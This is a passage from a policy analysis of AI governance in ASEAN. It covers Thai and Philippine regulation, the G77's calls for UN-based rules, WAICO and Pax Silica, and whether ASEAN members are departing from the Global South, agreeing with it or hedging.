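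Providers of listed systems would have to manage risk according to recognised standards and report serious incidents, and foreign providers would need a legal representative in Thailand. Companies using the systems would have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and inform the people affected. Those people could ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, a stronger protection than Vietnam's law gives rejected loan applicants.

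Under the principles, a contract would not be invalid merely because an AI system had concluded it, and the system's acts would count as those of the person using it. This would not apply to acts that the person could not have foreseen, if the other party knew or should have known that the system was not acting as intended.

At the end of 2025, Thailand still had no AI act. The Personal Data Protection Act, fully in force since 2022, applied when AI systems processed personal data, but unlike the EU's data-protection law, it gave people no general right to object to a fully automated decision. ETDA's AI governance guidelines were voluntary.

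Politics probably explains part of the delay. The Constitutional Court removed one prime minister in August 2024 and another in August 2025, and the AI committee got a new chair each time. The next prime minister dissolved the House that December, which left any AI bill to the parliament elected in February 2026. The agencies also took time to change their approach. They proposed detailed European-style rules in 2022, then spent much of the next three years looking for a lighter alternative.

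### The Philippines

The Philippines has more than one AI strategy. The Department of Trade and Industry published a roadmap in 2021 and a second version in July 2024, which added generative AI and came with a new research centre. The roadmap aims to make the country a regional centre for AI and help local firms adopt the technology. The Department of Science and Technology has a separate AI research programme, and the Department of Information and Communications Technology is responsible for digital government. None of the three departments has general authority over companies that build or use AI.

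In the Philippines, the National Privacy Commission comes closest to being an AI regulator, through the Data Privacy Act of 2012. In December 2024, it issued an advisory explaining how the act applies to AI systems that process personal data, including during training and testing. Companies need a lawful basis for using the data and must tell people about the system in terms they can understand. They should also assess privacy risks, check for bias and provide for human intervention. The commission can enforce the act, though the advisory itself creates no new offences.

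Under the commission's existing rules, the bank must notify the commission if it makes automated decisions about people or profiles them. An applicant can also ask for information about an automated process that is likely to be the sole basis for a significant decision. The Philippines, which has no AI law, therefore imposes a binding duty that the Guide does not. These rules cover only systems that use personal data, so software that controls a crane could fall outside them.

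Other Philippine bodies have acted within their own fields. Before the 2025 elections, for example, the Commission on Elections required candidates to disclose AI-generated campaign material.

Members of the Philippine Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps. In the House, Robert Ace Barbers introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI development authority, while Juan Carlos Atayde proposed protecting workers from being replaced by automation. These bills lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025. In the next Congress, Senator Pia Cayetano proposed a national AI commission with regulatory powers. The bills differ on who should regulate AI and what the rules should be, and each new agency would take over work that an existing department already does. This rivalry and the need to reintroduce bills after each election probably explain much of the delay.

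The lack of a national law also undermined a promise to the region. In January 2024, Philippine House Speaker Martin Romualdez said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the country would present ASEAN with a legal framework for AI, based on its own draft legislation, when it held the chair in 2026. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the voluntary Guide about two weeks later.

That plan required Congress to agree on a bill and then ten other governments to accept something like it. The 2023 bills lapsed before the Philippines took the ASEAN chair, and Romualdez resigned as speaker in September 2025 during a corruption scandal over flood-control projects. The other ASEAN members also had little reason to want a Philippine model, since Vietnam had just written its own AI law and several others preferred not to have one.

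DEFA was the main digital agreement of the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair. Negotiations on it had begun before Romualdez spoke in Davos, and it did not come from the Philippine bills. As far as the public record shows, the chairmanship produced no legal framework for AI.

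## ASEAN states and the call for UN-based rules

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Many of them negotiate together at the UN as the Group of 77 (G77), which was founded in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), their foreign ministers said that the group represents two-thirds of the world's nations. All eleven ASEAN members belong to it, even Singapore, one of the richest countries per head. The G77's positions on AI are therefore formally those of every ASEAN government, but they reveal little about how much any one government cares about them, because so many governments have to be able to accept the text.

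### What the G77 asks for

Calls for UN-based rules, meaning AI norms or institutions that states create through the UN, often combine three demands: a seat for every state, help with skills and computing power, and binding global rules. The G77 presses hard for the first two but much less for binding rules.

Developing countries want a say in how AI is governed. In July 2026, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, made the same case in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), arguing that a handful of large economies cannot decide the matter alone. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that Indonesia joined in January 2025, had also called for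 AI governance centred on the UN when they met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Their foreign ministers repeated the call that September, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). Attending talks also costs money, so in April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries.

The G77's most detailed requests are for help. It wants long-term support for universities, research centres and regulators rather than isolated training courses. It also wants fair access to data and infrastructure, and technology transfer on concessional terms, meaning below the market price. It proposes voluntary financing, so no rich country would have to pay.

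The G77 is much more cautious about binding rules. In August 2025, it spoke of an "urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks", which could mean a treaty. But in May 2026 it said that there was "no one-size-fits-all model" and warned against imposing standards that many countries lack the capacity to meet. It wanted stronger accountability for technology companies under both national and international law. The group did not ask for a treaty in that statement or in its July statement, where it insisted on respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", the freedom to choose one's own policies. ASEAN governments give much the same reasons for preferring a voluntary guide.

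### What ASEAN states did at the UN

The UN's work on civilian AI is based on three General Assembly resolutions. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024. China proposed the second, on capacity-building, that July. The third, in August 2025, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted all three without a vote, so ASEAN members accepted each of them, but there is no roll call to show which were enthusiastic.

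The G77 accepted the August 2025 resolution after eight months of negotiation. Its main priority was capacity-building, and it also wanted the Dialogue to have "a clear outcome". The outcome of the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

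allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because every UN member could join the General Assembly's debates on the resolutions. The figure probably refers to discussions in smaller groups, such as the G7. It still helps explain why a seat in Geneva matters to governments that those groups do not invite.

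At least two ASEAN members sent ministers to the Dialogue. Chea Vandeth represented Cambodia's prime minister, according to *Cambodia Joins Over 170 Nations to Shape Global AI Governance* (Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2026). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, described what her country had learnt about infrastructure, data, skills and public trust. She said the Dialogue could become "a community of AI gardeners" that builds each state's capacity (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention*). She did not ask for binding global rules. Singapore mostly offers help rather than seeking it, for example through a digital programme for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 UN members.

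ASEAN's Secretary-General came closer to endorsing global rules. Less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Kao (2026) warned in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* that the longer AI evolves "without universal rules", the harder it becomes to steer. He also presented the Guide as part of ASEAN's contribution to global governance. But the remark about universal rules was one sentence in a speech, and the Secretary-General cannot commit ASEAN's members to a policy they have not agreed to.

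### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The summit called on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and Guterres asked them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it.

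*PBB Desak Negara Susun Kerangka Manajemen Risiko AI dalam Setahun* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Guterres wanted the framework to rest on principles, as ASEAN's guidance does. The framework's independent oversight would be new for ASEAN, because the Guide makes outside testing optional. It might still suit ASEAN governments, since American and Chinese companies make the most advanced models and would bear most of the cost.

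ASEAN does not appear to have responded collectively by early December. That is weak evidence of reluctance, because less than two weeks had passed and ASEAN needs consensus for a joint position. The one-year deadline may slip, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December and his successor will have to take up the proposal.

Other proposals respond to the demand for help. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Bridgetown suggested that neighbouring countries share graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The UN's scientific panel has argued that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced systems. According to Koran Jakarta's *PBB* (2026), the panel recommends adapting models whose weights are free to download, using rented computing power and carefully selected local data. This is a more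 realistic aim for Laos or Timor-Leste than building a national rival to ChatGPT, though it leaves them dependent on whoever releases the models.

Four days before the Bridgetown summit, Indonesia's President Prabowo told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that developing countries "must not merely become consumers of technology", according to Antara's *Prabowo urges developing countries to play role in AI development* (2026). He said they needed access to AI, skills and research, and a part in shaping the technology. He also asked for technology sharing and investment. He called for a rules-based trade system with a working dispute mechanism, through the World Trade Organization, but his reported remarks do not include a call for binding rules on AI.

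### WAICO

The next day, Prabowo told China's president, Xi Jinping, that Indonesia had ratified its membership in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He said that WAICO would give countries like Indonesia a chance to build their own AI, access to skills and research, and a real voice (Sudrajat, 2026, *Indonesia Ratifikasi Keanggotaan di Organisasi Kerja Sama Kecerdasan Buatan Dunia*). He had asked for almost exactly these things in the appeal.

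China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. Chea Vandeth signed for Cambodia, ten days after attending the UN Dialogue in Geneva. Brunei and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members.

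The other four, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste, are not on the list of 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which covers signatures up to August. Singapore has an invitation. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 9 September that the government was considering the invitation and that ASEAN had no position on WAICO.

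WAICO is an independent organisation with its own legal personality. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing, the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of WAICO's stated priorities is to support the UN's work on AI. These ties do not give the General Assembly any control over WAICO. A Council makes its decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out.

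WAICO therefore only partly meets the demand for a seat. SESEC notes WAICO's claim that any state can join, but in August it had 37 members, compared with the UN's 193, and the United States, Japan and most of Europe had not joined. The G77 calls the UN the most legitimate forum, yet dozens of its members, including seven from ASEAN, have joined WAICO, which is outside the UN. They may see no contradiction, since WAICO could provide training and technology while the UN remains the place for a worldwide agreement. Indonesia's chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, justified signing partly by citing the UN Charter.

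WAICO is better suited to the demand for help, since its priorities include training, joint research, and matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers. SESEC's account describes no rules that AI companies would have to follow, and it leaves open whether members will influence WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. The second outcome is a real risk because most members have little AI capability of their own, and a country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems may find it expensive to switch.

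China can already cite some results from AI cooperation in Southeast Asia. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, describes a bilingual disease-detection system that a Chinese border city uses with neighbouring Vietnamese provinces, and crop-monitoring software in Laos and Cambodia. China and ASEAN have named 2027 their year of AI cooperation. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

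### Groups led by richer states

ASEAN members also take part in groups led by the United States and its allies. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the chair. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a wider Friends Group supports the process. At the group's forum in Tokyo in March 2026, Indonesia asked for common standards and for capacity-building in developing countries, according to Batam News Asia's *Indonesia Prepares AI Presidential Regulation to Balance Innovation and Accountability*. This is a familiar G77 request.

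Pax Silica is a US-led group whose members cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Singapore was one of seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025, and the Philippines joined in April 2026. The declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Singapore's MDDI (2025) describes the declaration as non-binding. The Philippines gets a 4,000-acre industrial zone on the island of Luzon in return for joining. Protesters in Manila object that the arrangement would put the country's minerals at the service of foreign corporations.

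The declaration is mainly about supply chains, but the United States has also used Pax Silica to promote pro-growth policies over strict AI rules. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement committing them to this approach, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Joining Pax Silica does not by itself commit Singapore or the Philippines to the same approach.

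| ASEAN members | WAICO, August 2026 | Pax Silica declaration, early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Signed on 16 July | Not signed |
| Brunei, Vietnam | Signed on 31 July | Not signed |
| Philippines, Singapore | Not signed | Signed |
| Thailand, Timor-Leste | Not signed | Not signed |

No ASEAN member had joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. Joining both was possible, since Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and also appears among Pax Silica's members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). But the United States may be growing less tolerant of dual membership. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) cites a draft US letter warning Pax Silica partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

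ASEAN members on both sides of this divide signed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore had signed by 21 February, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026). The declaration's call for wider access to AI resources was much easier to support than a choice between Washington and Beijing.

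### Whether the Guide and UN texts compete

The Guide advises companies, while the UN's texts on AI are mostly about what governments should do, so a government can follow both. It could support a UN resolution on trustworthy AI and then tell its companies to use the Guide to put the resolution into practice. Used this way, the Guide would fit Kao's description of it as a contribution to global governance.

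Unlike Vietnam's AI law, the UN texts are not legally binding. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics is not a treaty. The scientific panel provides evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue's mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. None of these texts imposes a duty on the hypothetical bank from the earlier sections, so it could remove its loan officers without breaching them.

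Governments may copy agreed UN texts into national law, and officials can cite them when a company or a stronger state pushes back. Much the same is true of the ASEAN Guide, so UN texts are not much more binding than ASEAN's at present.

If the framework that Guterres wants became binding, it could conflict with some national rules. For example, if it required an independent evaluation before a company released an advanced model, a government that let companies assess themselves would have to change its rules or stay out. The framework could also help small states, which cannot evaluate every foreign model themselves. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that the conditions of sale had to let a buyer cut off a model in an emergency. Small states such as Barbados and Laos could hardly impose that condition on a large AI company on their own.

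### Departure, agreement or hedging

The Guide and the G77 focus on different subjects but do not take opposing positions, though the differences can be read as ASEAN departing from the Global South. The Guide addresses firms and says little about the G77's main complaint, that a few countries and companies control the chips, data and models. It also does not discuss who bears the environmental costs of data centres, another G77 concern. The Guide draws partly on OECD and EU texts, but this is weak evidence of a departure, because it also draws on UNESCO, and the G77 itself endorses transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias.

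The G77 and ASEAN both mostly ask for flexibility rather than binding rules. This weakens the argument that ASEAN states depart from ASEAN's own approach when they support the G77's call for UN-based rules. Some commentators do want ASEAN to go further. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) suggests that Singapore could continue work on a regional regulation as ASEAN's next chair. The G77's statements offer little support for either side of this disagreement about what ASEAN should do.

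Kao's speech is the clearest official case for the opposite reading, that ASEAN agrees with the Global South. The record at the UN mostly supports this. ASEAN's members belong to the G77, accepted the resolutions, and have spoken in Geneva and Shenzhen in favour of building every country's capacity. But agreeing committed them to little, since the resolutions imposed no duties and the financing was voluntary. A vote on a binding framework, or a request for compulsory payments, would be a better test of their agreement.

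Others see the members as hedging, keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. Simanjuntak (2026), in *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica*, argues that most Southeast Asian governments prefer separate deals with Washington to visible membership of its group. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia all signed trade agreements with the United States before they joined WAICO. Wong and colleagues think that ASEAN members can draw on both American and Chinese technology "to a surprising degree". They have good reason to try, because countries that rely on American models can lose access quickly. In June 2026, the US government abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, though it later lifted the order.

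Hedging explains ASEAN members' relations with the United States and China better than it explains their views on UN rules. Supporting the UN does not harm a government's relations with either power, so it is not much of a hedge. Hedging also explains some members' behaviour better than others'. Simanjuntak cites a 2026 survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in which 76.8 per cent of Philippine respondents would choose the United States over China if they had to, so the Philippines' decision to join Pax Silica looks more like taking a side than hedging. In Singapore, 66.3 per cent would choose China, so the government's decision to sign is more plausibly an attempt at balance.

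Officials tend to reject the idea that they are choosing between camps. Wisit Wisitsora-At, the senior civil servant at Thailand's digital ministry, said at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok in June 2025 that Thailand would not take sides (The Star, *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, 2025). Singapore's government told parliament that its partnerships serve different purposes and that comparing them one by one is not very meaningful. If Singapore accepts the invitation to WAICO while remaining in Pax Silica, it will be the first ASEAN member to test that argument.
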